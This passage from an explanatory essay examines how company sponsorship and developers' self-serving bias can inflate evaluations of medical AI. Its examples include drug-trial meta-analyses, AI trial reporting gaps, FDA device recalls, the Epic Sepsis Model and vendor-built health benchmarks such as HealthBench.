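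Hospitals therefore need to check each subgroup's results locally, but many have too few patients. If a hospital has only ten cases in a subgroup, a model that flags all ten could still have a true sensitivity of about 72%. Hospitals that use the same model could pool their results to get a more precise average for the subgroup, but that average could hide a hospital where the model fails.

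## Does it matter who pays for the evaluation?

Hospitals with too few patients to test a model themselves have to rely on published evaluations, which the company selling the model has often paid for. Sponsorship bias, the tendency of a study to favour whoever paid for it, can occur without fraud. A study that reports every number accurately can still mislead, because its result depends on decisions that the sponsor made or influenced.

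### Seven decisions that can favour a sponsor

The first decision in an evaluation is which question to ask. Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* that private funders treat research as an investment and look for short-term returns. A company that sells software for reading chest X-rays will want to show that it detects a collapsed lung as reliably as a radiologist. A hospital may care more about whether its patients would do better with the software, or whether hiring another radiologist would do more good for the same money. Even an honest study of how well the software detects a collapsed lung can't settle either question.

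The sponsor can also influence the comparator, meaning what the product is tested against. *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* (Kakazu, Assis and colleagues, 2025) covers 28 comparisons from trials of digital treatments for insomnia, mostly apps. In 23 of them, the control group had no treatment, a place on a waiting list, or minimal help such as advice on sleep habits. Kakazu and colleagues know of only three trials that compared digital therapy with therapy in person, and no manufacturer ran or paid for any of them. A company that sells an AI ward score can similarly compare its product with no score at all and leave out NEWS, the simple score that beat two AI products.

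Excluding difficult patients or images can raise a score substantially. In 2020 Emma Beede and co-workers at Google described how clinics in Thailand used the company's AI system for diabetic eye disease. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs because their quality was too low. (Google published this itself, so companies don't always hide a product's weaknesses.) Suppose 100 people have the disease, and the system rejects the photographs of 21 and flags 71 of the other 79. A study that excludes the rejected photographs will report a sensitivity of 90%, even though the system flagged only 71% of the people with the disease.

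Researchers judge a trial's success by a measure called an endpoint. Some endpoints, such as survival, matter directly to patients, while others are surrogates, such as a cholesterol level or the number of abnormalities found on a scan. Surrogates are quicker and cheaper to measure, but a product can improve one without helping anybody. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, and 189 of them reported only surrogates. The title of an article on FDA-cleared devices gives the equivalent figures for AI: *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Researchers without sponsors use surrogates too, so choosing one isn't in itself a sign of bias.

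A sponsor who can watch the results accumulate can benefit from stopping a study early. If a model makes no difference to patients, a single test at the usual 5% significance level has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a difference. That chance rises to about 14% if the team tests five times, once after each additional 20% of the patients, and stops at the first significant result. Well-run trials avoid this by setting stricter thresholds for early tests. A study of stored records often has no planned end, so a developer can keep adding months of data until the result looks good, and readers will have no way of knowing.

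Researchers also have choices in the analysis, including how to count people who give up on the treatment. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps every patient in the group they were assigned to. Without it, an app can look better than it is, because the people who keep using it tend to be those it helps. Among the insomnia comparisons, 7 of the 16 with no company involvement used an intention-to-treat analysis, compared with 2 of the 12 with some involvement, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. In a study of a predictive model, the analyst might choose the threshold after seeing which one gives the best sensitivity.

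The last decision is whether to publish. Suppose a company tests a model with a true sensitivity of 80% at four hospitals, each with 50 patients who have the condition. The four results will differ by chance, and the highest will be about 86% on average. If the company publishes only that one, the study will have been properly conducted, but readers will see an inflated result.

### Evidence from drugs and devices

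*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organization that specializes in combining medical evidence, drew on 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other funding. The industry studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 other studies found this, about 76 of every 100 industry studies would. Industry studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The estimate for harms was too imprecise to show whether funding mattered.

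The reviewers also found that industry studies were about as good as other studies at assigning patients randomly and following them up, and better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who received which treatment. But the industry studies' conclusions agreed with their results less often, so part of the bias seems to enter when authors interpret what they found. Authors without sponsors also make their results sound better in their abstracts than they were. Cochrane concludes that standard assessments of risk of bias cannot explain the more favourable results of industry studies.

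Comparing company-funded trials with other trials can't separate the effect of funding from the quality of the drugs, since companies may test better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials that tested the same drugs against the same competitors, using 509 published randomized, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials that compared it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

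Trials of another antidepressant, paroxetine, show how the calculation works. The table gives the average share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half.

| Paroxetine's manufacturer | Paroxetine | Placebo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Involved | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Not involved | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The sponsorship effect is the difference between the last two numbers, or 14 percentage points. To combine many drugs, Oostrom fitted an equation that amounts to

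*y* = *β* × *S* + *G* + other adjustments + chance

Here *y* is a drug's benefit over the placebo, or over the weakest drug in the trial if there was no placebo. *S* is 1 if the drug's manufacturer was involved and 0 if not. *G* is a separate number for each drug in each pairing, which accounts for how good the drug really is against that competitor, and *β* is the difference in benefit when the manufacturer is involved. The estimate of *β* was 0.17 standard deviations, or 49% of the average benefit of 0.35.

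The widely quoted 49% comes from a comparison in which some of the trials without the manufacturer's money were paid for by a rival company, which had an interest in the opposite result. Oostrom found an effect of 83% when comparing only industry-funded trials with one another, and 39% when comparing industry-funded trials with trials that had no company involvement. The 39% is a better guide to what an independent evaluation would change.

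Most of the effect seems to come from which trials get published. The number of patients, trial length, dose and other recorded features explained only about 4% of it, although the margin of error runs up to 45% and some design features weren't recorded. Sponsored trials were much more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, but this pattern was weak for unsponsored drugs. Adding 77 unpublished trials reduced the effect by 20%.

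Oostrom had results for only 23% of the 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones in the data, publication bias explains between half and 90% of the effect. The 90% figure requires counting each unpublished trial 19 times, so it is only a rough estimate.

The study is also limited to psychiatric drugs. Kush Dhody, president of a company that runs trials for others, warned in Drug Discovery News that the result may not apply to other conditions. Even within psychiatry, the result comes mainly from antidepressant trials, and there were too few antipsychotic trials to show a clear effect.

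Sponsors are involved in much of the research that doctors read most. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 highly cited trials. Companies at least partly funded 409 of them (68%), and the conclusions of 364 of those (89%) favoured the sponsor's product. The share with favourable conclusions was 92% when companies were the only funders and 80% when others also contributed.

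The 89% is weak evidence that funding affects results, because Siena and colleagues give no matching figure for trials without company funding, and successful treatments probably attract more citations whoever pays for the trial. The gap between 92% and 80% is more informative, but the two groups of trials also tested different products.

### What is known about AI

In 2024, Ryan Han and co-workers reviewed 86 randomized trials of AI, of which 70 (81%) reported a positive result on their main endpoint. If 90% of the products worked, and each trial of a working product had a 90% chance of detecting the effect, about 81% of trials would be positive without any bias. The same figure could arise if many products did nothing and their developers never published those trials. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing how many trials went unreported.

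He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies in reported results between trial registries and journal articles*, found 3,710 registered trials of clinical AI, of which 1,106 were complete. Only 455 trials had results in a registry, a journal or both, equivalent to about 41% of the completed trials. Some of the trials without results had finished recently and may still publish.

For 26 trials, He and colleagues could compare 28 journal articles with the results in the registry. No article matched its registry entry completely. Fifteen articles left out some secondary outcomes (measures other than the main one), and 15 reported fewer types or cases of harm than the registry. The main result changed direction in two articles, and in nine others there was too little information to check.

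These omissions don't show an effect of company money, because He and colleagues did not compare them by funder. They also found that trials led by medical or academic institutions, with no commercial funding, made up 61% of registrations but only about half of the trials with results. Academics may therefore leave more trials unreported than companies do, perhaps because no product or regulatory decision depends on the results.

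Evidence about products already on sale often comes from their makers. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found peer-reviewed evidence for 36 of 100 AI products on the European market in 2020. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in the follow-up *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found at least one paper for 66% of 173 products in 2023. After checking authors, funding and disclosures, they classed 45% of the newer papers as independent of the vendor, compared with 49% of the earlier ones, a small fall that could be due to chance.

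Antonissen and colleagues did not report whether the vendors' papers had better results than the independent ones, but they did report what the papers measured. In the newer group, 57% tested the accuracy of the software by itself. About 24% examined its effect on doctors' decisions, patients or costs, about the same share as before.

Buyers of some devices have no clinical evidence to read. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's records of recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a faulty product. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the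 devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls.

Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch products too quickly. But large companies also sell more units, which gives faults more chances to appear, and may have better systems for noticing them.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of 903 devices, found a weaker link between recalls and missing validation. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. This gap shrank considerably once the team adjusted for other differences, such as whether a device included hardware. For a typical device, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped widely.

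Having a study on file may not be much assurance either. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a clinical study, and only four of those studies came with details of their design. Recalls show what can happen when evidence is thin, but we can learn little from them about who paid for that evidence.

Companies also pay the doctors who choose, recommend and sometimes test their products. In *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Bergman, Patel and Shah (2025) traced $59.3 million in non-research payments to 46,315 US clinicians between 2017 and 2023, an average of about $1,280 each. Almost all of the clinicians received food or drink. The money was unevenly spread. Three quarters of the heart-rhythm specialists in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people,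 received something, and one company paid 82.5% of that specialty's total.

Another team, led by David-Dan Nguyen, included research money and payments to hospitals in its total, which was $120.2 million for the same years, according to Psychiatric News' *Physician Payments by Companies With AI-Powered Medical Devices Increasing*. The team could link payments to only 79 of 846 AI devices.

Some of the other manufacturers presumably paid nobody, but many may not have had to report their payments. Palmer (2025) explains in *As medical AI use grows, industry payments to providers remain opaque* that US disclosure rules mainly cover products that need FDA authorization and that public insurance pays for directly. Hospitals usually receive no separate insurance payment for software that reads scans. The rules also omit payments to hospital managers who are not doctors, even those on the committee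 that decides what to buy. Such payments could affect which products hospitals adopt, but they don't show that any particular study was biased.

The study of digital insomnia therapy compared trials by sponsorship and found no detectable difference in how much patients improved between the 12 comparisons with company involvement and the 16 without. However, the benefit varied so much from trial to trial that the study could have missed a difference as large as the average benefit. It also left out Sleepio, one of the best-known products, because most of Sleepio's trials use a different sleep questionnaire. Many of those trials have authors who work for the manufacturer.

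Kakazu and colleagues found weaker methods in the sponsored trials of insomnia apps. Of the comparisons without company involvement, 15 of 16 reported an acceptable dropout rate, but only 6 of the 12 with company involvement did. The Cochrane review had found the reverse, with similar methods but more favourable results in industry studies. Insomnia apps treat patients, whereas most clinical AI makes predictions about them, so even Kakazu and colleagues' comparison is only partly relevant.

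The surveys of AI trials, marketed products, recalls and payments do not compare the measured performance of AI in company-funded and other evaluations. The claim that company money inflates this performance therefore rests largely on analogy with drugs. Cochrane found that sponsorship was linked to favourable conclusions about equally for drugs and devices, which gives some support for extending the claim to devices, though only four papers addressed this.

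Sponsorship bias could be larger or smaller for AI than for drugs. A company can test a model on stored records in an afternoon, without asking a patient or registering a trial, so it can easily run many tests and publish only a few. But a hospital that has the software can check it on its own patients far more cheaply than anyone can repeat a drug trial.

### The case for company funding

Companies pay for studies that nobody else would fund. Khan and colleagues report that private industry in Canada put C$26.4 billion into science and engineering research in 2024, more than twice what governments did. Without vendors' papers, even more of the radiology products would have had no published evidence. Industry's role as a funder explains why so many studies are sponsored, but not why sponsored studies of the same drug report results more favorable to the sponsor.

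Public money can sometimes fund an evaluation in place of a commercial sponsor, and the result can still be favourable. MASAI, a trial of AI in breast screening with more than 100,000 women, relied on Swedish public and charitable funding. Radiologists who used the AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do.

Cochrane found the methods of industry-funded research as good as those of other research on most formal checks, and among the 600 highly cited trials, those funded only by companies more often had a full protocol available (92% against 72%). But these checks mostly assess how well a trial answered its question. A trial with a weak comparator or an unimportant endpoint can pass them, and so can the one favourable trial out of four. Industry trials can therefore have good methods and still produce the results that Cochrane and Oostrom found. Good methods also can't be assumed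 in digital health, where the sponsored insomnia trials did worse.

The strongest defence of company-funded trials is that companies test products they already expect to work. A sensible company would not spend millions on a trial of a model that failed every early test. This could account for much of the 89% in the highly cited trials and the 81% in AI trials, and some of the difference in the Cochrane review. Oostrom found that companies do tend to test more effective drugs, but also that they compare them with weaker competitors.

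The defence that companies pick winners to test cannot account for the 49%, which comes from the same drugs in the same pairings. Restricting the analysis to trials after the drug's approval reduced the effect by only 15%, so luck in early trials, which the manufacturer usually pays for, seems to explain little of it. For AI, the defence is hard to assess because companies often don't publish the early tests that help them pick a winner.

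### Changing how trials are run

The most established remedy is to register a trial, with a fixed analysis plan, before it starts. Leading medical journals have required registration since 2005. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, and that it shrank after the requirement began, although other rules and habits changed over the same period.

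A plan for an AI trial would need to specify the main endpoint, the threshold, the stopping rule, and how to handle images that the model rejects. It makes a poor question or a weak comparator visible earlier but does not correct either.

Registration is less useful if people do it late or not at all. Only 6.6% of the 28,248 publications on clinical AI that He and colleagues examined gave a registration number, though many were not trials and didn't need one. They also found 181 articles that appeared within a year of the trial's start, and suspect that some teams registered only when a journal asked. When a study uses stored records, a developer can see the results first and write the plan afterwards. A better safeguard in that case is for an outside body to keep the test data, run the finished model once and publish the score.

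An independent statistician can prevent the sponsor from choosing a convenient threshold or quietly excluding dropouts, but by then the sponsor has already chosen the patients and the comparator. Company employees alone analyzed 37% of the highly cited trials that had only company funding, compared with 4% of the rest. Outsiders could rarely check these analyses, because only one of the 303 company-funded trials had already made its data available to others.

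It also helps to know what the sponsor did. Of 95 statin trials that declared industry funding, only 20 disclosed the sponsor's role. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, now recommends that authors describe this role.

Under pooled funding, companies pay into a common fund, and an independent body decides what to test and who will test it. Italy has done this for medicines since 2005, with a 5% levy on drug companies' promotional spending. An AI fund could compare several vendors' products on the same patients, which no single vendor has much reason to pay for. The fund would have to be large, because a trial that measures patient outcomes can take years. By then, the vendors may have replaced the versions being tested.

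Requiring trials to publish their results addresses the cause best supported by Oostrom's findings. Oostrom and Dhody both prefer this to removing sponsors, because trials depend on industry money. A 2007 US law requires many drug and device trials to post their results within a year of completion, and He and colleagues want regulators to apply the same principles to AI. However, Oostrom cites a 2020 estimate that fewer than half of trials complied with the law, at a time when the government had never imposed a fine.

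A duty that covered only trials would also miss most testing of AI. A company could still test its model on stored records from four hospitals, publish the best result and withhold the other three.

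## Do developers overrate their own models?

Even a researcher with no sponsor can test a model at four hospitals and publish only the best result, sincerely believing that something went wrong in the other three tests. This tendency to judge evidence in one's own favour, often without noticing, is called self-serving bias. Some of the clearest evidence for it comes from experiments on legal disputes.

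Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed these experiments in 1997. Students read 27 pages of testimony, police reports and maps from a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Before they negotiated, each privately guessed how much a judge who had seen the same material had awarded. On average, the students playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 more than those playing the driver, even though a close guess earned a cash bonus.

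A later experiment varied when the students learned their roles. The gap between the two sides' guesses was about $18,600 when they knew their role before reading, but $6,900 when they learned it afterwards. Having a stake therefore seems to change how people take in evidence, not only what they are willing to claim. Warning students about the bias didn't narrow the gap, and they expected their opponents to be biased but not themselves.

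People also check bad news more carefully than good news. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students a fake medical test, a strip of paper that never changed colour. Some students believed that an unchanged strip meant good health, and others that it meant a risk of disease. The second group waited longer for the colour to change and repeated the test more often. Similarly, a developer whose model has a disappointing AUROC of 0.62 will probably look for a bug, while one whose model scores 0.92 may start writing the paper. Bugs can raise or lower a score, but developers who work like this will mostly find the ones that lower it.

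Disclosing or removing company funding is a remedy for sponsorship bias, but it does little about self-serving bias, because a researcher on a public grant still has a career and years of work at stake.

### Choices that leave room for it

Developers make many decisions that have no single right answer, such as how to define the outcome a model predicts. *AI and Internet of Things for Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Remote Monitoring* (Montenegro, Gielen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies on predicting flare-ups of a chronic lung disease. Three studies identified flare-ups by doctors' judgement, four by events such as a hospital admission or a change of medication, two by symptoms, and several others by rules the researchers had written themselves. A developer who tries three definitions and keeps the one the model predicts best can easily find a medical reason for the choice.

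Developers also choose what to compare a model with. An AUROC of 0.85 is less impressive if a free score already achieves 0.83, as Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Algorithm to Bedside*. Many papers omit this comparison. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification* (Orozco-Romero, Pariona-Torres and Cornejo, 2026) reviewed 47 recent studies of AI for type 2 diabetes. In 29 of them, the only comparison was with other algorithms or a plain statistical baseline. Only eight compared the AI with a conventional test, risk score or clinical model on the same patients.

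Even the review's summary contains a weak comparison. It states that AI "consistently outperformed" a standard blood test for diabetes, and compares one model's accuracy of 96.7% with the blood test's sensitivity of 49%. Accuracy and sensitivity are different measures, and the 49% comes from other patients.

Machine learning's advantage over logistic regression can disappear when the comparison is fairer. In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and co-workers collected 282 comparisons of the two methods in clinical prediction. Machine learning had the higher AUROC in comparisons at high risk of bias, by an amount equivalent to a rise from 0.75 to 0.81, but there was no difference on average in those at low risk.

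Leakage occurs when information that a model shouldn't have gets into its training or its inputs. A scan of a coronary artery, for example, consists of many nearly identical frames. If a developer assigns frames to the training and test sets at random, the model can score well by recognizing arteries from the training set. *Artificial intelligence for the analysis of intracoronary optical coherence tomography images* (Van der Waerden, Volleberg and colleagues, 2025) therefore checked whether each study had kept all the frames of a scan in the same set.

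Artificial patients can cause the same problem. Several teams had used one public dataset of electrical recordings of the womb to predict premature birth, and reported near-perfect results. In 2021 Gilles Vandewiele and colleagues showed that some of these teams had added artificial cases before splitting the data, so the training set contained near-copies of patients in the test set. When Vandewiele's team split the data first, the high accuracy disappeared. At least one of the diabetes studies has the same flaw.

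Leakage is usually an honest error, but a developer who is pleased with the score has less reason to look for it.

The choice of measure can also make a model look better than it is. One diabetes model, based on a survey of 29,509 US adults, had an AUROC of 0.82 and an accuracy of 85%, but a sensitivity of 12%. Accuracy was high because most people in the survey did not have diabetes and the model rarely flagged anyone. Other studies emphasized a score from the training data and reported the lower validation score separately. In one, these scores were 0.705 and 0.666.

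A developer must also decide when to stop tuning. Suppose someone trains 20 equally good models, each with a true AUROC of 0.75. Each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, roughly what one would expect from 1,000 test patients, 100 of whom have the condition. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value on average:

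0.75 + 1.87 × 0.03 ≈ 0.81

The chance that at least one model will reach 0.80 is 62%. The best-scoring model will drop to about 0.75 on new patients. Developers usually test all their models on the same patients, so the errors are partly shared and the best score is inflated less. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the best score would average about 0.78.

There is evidence that researchers search for better scores. Papers often call a model "good" or "excellent" if its AUROC exceeds 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, although these thresholds have no scientific basis. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) extracted 306,888 AUROC values from the abstracts of 96,986 papers. They excluded confidence limits and values rounded to one decimal place, sorted the rest into bins 0.01 wide, and compared the distribution with a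 smooth curve. They found more values than expected just above each threshold and fewer just below, with discrepancies in the thousands.

Journals could produce this pattern by rejecting unexciting work, even if researchers never searched for a higher score. But White and colleagues also found an excess of scores above 0.8 in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results, so rejection by journals probably doesn't fully explain it. We can't tell from the pattern which scores are inflated, or whether the researchers knew they were inflating them. Some may have tried one more model in good faith because they saw 0.79 as a failure.

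Finally, developers choose how to describe their results. Yuan and Tan, in *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, examined 423 medical AI studies from 2023. In 101 of them (24%), the researchers recommended clinical use without any external validation in the same study, though some of those models may have been externally validated elsewhere. In 56% of the studies, the abstract's conclusions focused selectively on significant results, and 71% used strong phrases such as "clearly shows" in the main text. Such phrases are weaker evidence of bias than the recommendations, because a strong result can justify them.

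### The Epic Sepsis Model

Several of these choices mattered for the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems sells electronic record software to more than half of US hospitals, and in 2018 it released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed the model, a penalized logistic regression with about 50 variables, on 405,000 patient encounters from three health organizations. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which gave each patient a new score between 0 and 100 every 20 minutes.

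Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who later tested the model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model learned to predict the sepsis clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it, but the patients who most need a warning are those whose sepsis nobody has noticed. The model's inputs also included antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment.

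Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021 Singh and co-workers published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They used a definition of sepsis closer to that of US public health agencies, excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Only 12% of the patients with an alert went on to have sepsis.

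Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. But the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and raising it would have reduced false alarms only by missing more patients with sepsis. The choice of threshold also can't account for the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC measures performance across all thresholds.

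Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had counted the same 183 patients but described them as only 7% of those with sepsis. Both descriptions are accurate, and each supports the argument of the side that used it.

Singh attributed the disagreement to the definition and timing of sepsis, and did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong. In a later study from the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues showed how much timing matters. They scored the model on 77,582 hospital stays in three ways, changing only which of its predictions counted.

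| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment either | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A developer could report 0.87 without inventing anything, although many of the predictions behind it came too late to help. The 0.47 is closer to what a doctor needs to know, but it errs in the other direction, because counting only predictions made before treatment leaves the model with much less data about each patient. A simple model that Kamran and colleagues built without data on clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Part of the Epic model's drop therefore reflects how hard it is to predict sepsis early, and not only the model's reliance on doctors' decisions.

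The model also had favourable evaluations. Epic's director of nursing informatics told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that it identified about 10% more patients with sepsis than SIRS, an older checklist, while alerting for 27% fewer patients. That was Epic's own analysis, but a randomized study at MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland, found that emergency patients received antibiotics almost an hour sooner when staff could see the model's warning. A model with an unimpressive AUROC can still help if it prompts staff to act. Pharmacists and doctors at MetroHealth had also agreed how to respond to each warning, so the study tested that agreement as well as the model.

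Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in August 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company had started work on it in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared. The new version uses Sepsis-3, a definition based on organ failure and suspected infection. Epic's spokesperson said Sepsis-3 didn't exist when the company developed its first model. An international group had published it in 2016, two years before that model's release.

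Epic's own figures for the second version of its sepsis model have held up. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had given the researchers in a video meeting. The first version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84.

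The new model still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60%, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The sensitivity calculation also leaves out some patients, because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, this rule excluded 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there to about 42%, although many of these patients were probably so ill on arrival that no model could have given useful warning.

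As of August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the first.

### Do outsiders get worse results?

If developers overrate their models, tests by other people should give lower scores. The strongest evidence comes from tools that estimate whether a prisoner or psychiatric patient will become violent. In 2013 Jay Singh, Martin Grann and Seena Fazel combined 83 studies of such tools. They measured performance by the diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds of a high-risk rating in people who became violent with the odds in those who did not. The ratio was 6.2 when a tool's designers or translators were among the authors, and 3.1 when they were not. If a tool wrongly flags 30% of the people who stay non-violent, a ratio of 6.2 means it correctly flags 73% of those who become violent, and a ratio of 3.1 means it flags 57%. None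 of the 25 studies by designers or translators disclosed this interest.

Violence-risk tools are mostly checklists that a professional fills in after an interview, so a designer may get better results by scoring people more skilfully. Software that calculates a risk from a hospital record leaves less room for skill, and the authorship effect seems to be smaller there. In 2015 George Siontis and co-workers followed up 127 new clinical prediction models. The models' AUROC fell by a median of 0.04 on external validation when the new study shared authors with the original, and by 0.05 when it did not. But only 22 of the 127 models had a validation by entirely different people, and those may not be typical.

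In some fields, there are almost no independent validations for comparison. Groot, Bindels and colleagues (2021), in *Availability and reporting quality of external validations of machine-learning prediction models*, found 18 external validations of models for orthopaedic surgery, 17 of which shared an author with the original study. All 18 reported that the model still ranked patients well, but 17 were at high risk of bias, mainly because of small samples or missing calibration results. The standard for ranking well was also lenient, since an AUROC above 0.70 could meet it even after a large fall from the original result. Two of the reviewers, Michiel Bongers and Aditya Karhade, had led some of the studies under review.

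Only 11 of the 47 studies in the diabetes review externally validated a model, and eight of these reported comparable internal and external AUROCs for the same model. The external AUROC was lower in six studies and higher in two, with a median change of about −0.03. The largest fall was from 0.851 to 0.785. These eight teams chose to test their models elsewhere and publish the results, so the typical model's AUROC may fall more.

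A fall of this kind does not show that anyone was biased, because overfitting in a small sample or a different mix of patients can also cause it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second Epic model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Its AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and a model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. A hospital that tested the model only on admitted patients would therefore see a large fall from 0.89, even if both evaluations were done correctly.

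The definition of the outcome had a similar effect in that study. The AUROC was 0.94 with the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting and 0.85 with one designed for public health surveillance. Performance also varies between hospitals. External validations of the first Epic model have produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of possible reasons for such variation, based on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals.

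A 2019 competition to predict sepsis shows how far a model's score can fall when its developers cannot choose a favorable test. The organizers gave patient records from two hospital systems to more than 100 teams, then tested the teams' models on unseen patients from those two systems and a third. The winning model scored 0.43 at each of the first two systems and −0.12 at the third, on a scale where 1 was the best possible result and 0 was the score for never raising an alarm.

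A set of doubtful choices that all favor the developers' own model would be stronger evidence of self-serving bias, because honest mistakes should lower scores about as often as they raise them. The excess of AUROCs just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 is evidence of this kind, and so is the greater advantage of machine learning in the weaker comparisons. Neither proves unconscious bias, because deliberate exaggeration could produce the same patterns.

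### Makers' own health benchmarks

Companies that make large language models often report their models' results on tests they designed themselves. In May 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which 262 doctors wrote marking criteria. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks each answer against the criteria. OpenAI's o3 came first with 60%, ahead of xAI's Grok 3 with 54% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 52%.

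OpenAI checked the automatic marking against doctors' judgements and released the conversations and code, so competitors can repeat the test. But a company that decides what counts as a good answer may also train its models to give that kind of answer, and they could then score best even if the test isn't rigged. The published conversations can also leak into the training data of later models.

A few weeks later, Microsoft tested a diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which it had converted into step-by-step exercises. The system diagnosed up to 85.5% correctly, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists facing cases that often puzzle specialists, and they could not use search engines, books or colleagues. Microsoft disclosed these conditions, but they make the result weak evidence of how the system would compare with doctors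 working normally.

Independent researchers have tended to ask different questions from developers. Andrew Bean and co-workers at Oxford ran a randomized study, first released in 2025 and published in 2026, in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Three language models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the scenarios directly. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Participants using the models often left out important details or overlooked a correct suggestion. The models, including GPT-4o, are much weaker than those of late 2026, but a better model does not necessarily improve the way people describe their symptoms.

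In February 2026 a team at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, on 60 scenarios written by clinicians. The service underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people normally use the service.

The two tests measure different things, so the 52% doesn't show that HealthBench scores are inflated. Independent evaluators can also have a stake in their results. A dramatic failure is easier to publish than a confirmation that a product works, so a researcher who finds a failure may also be slow to look for mistakes in the study.

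### Taking choices away from the developer

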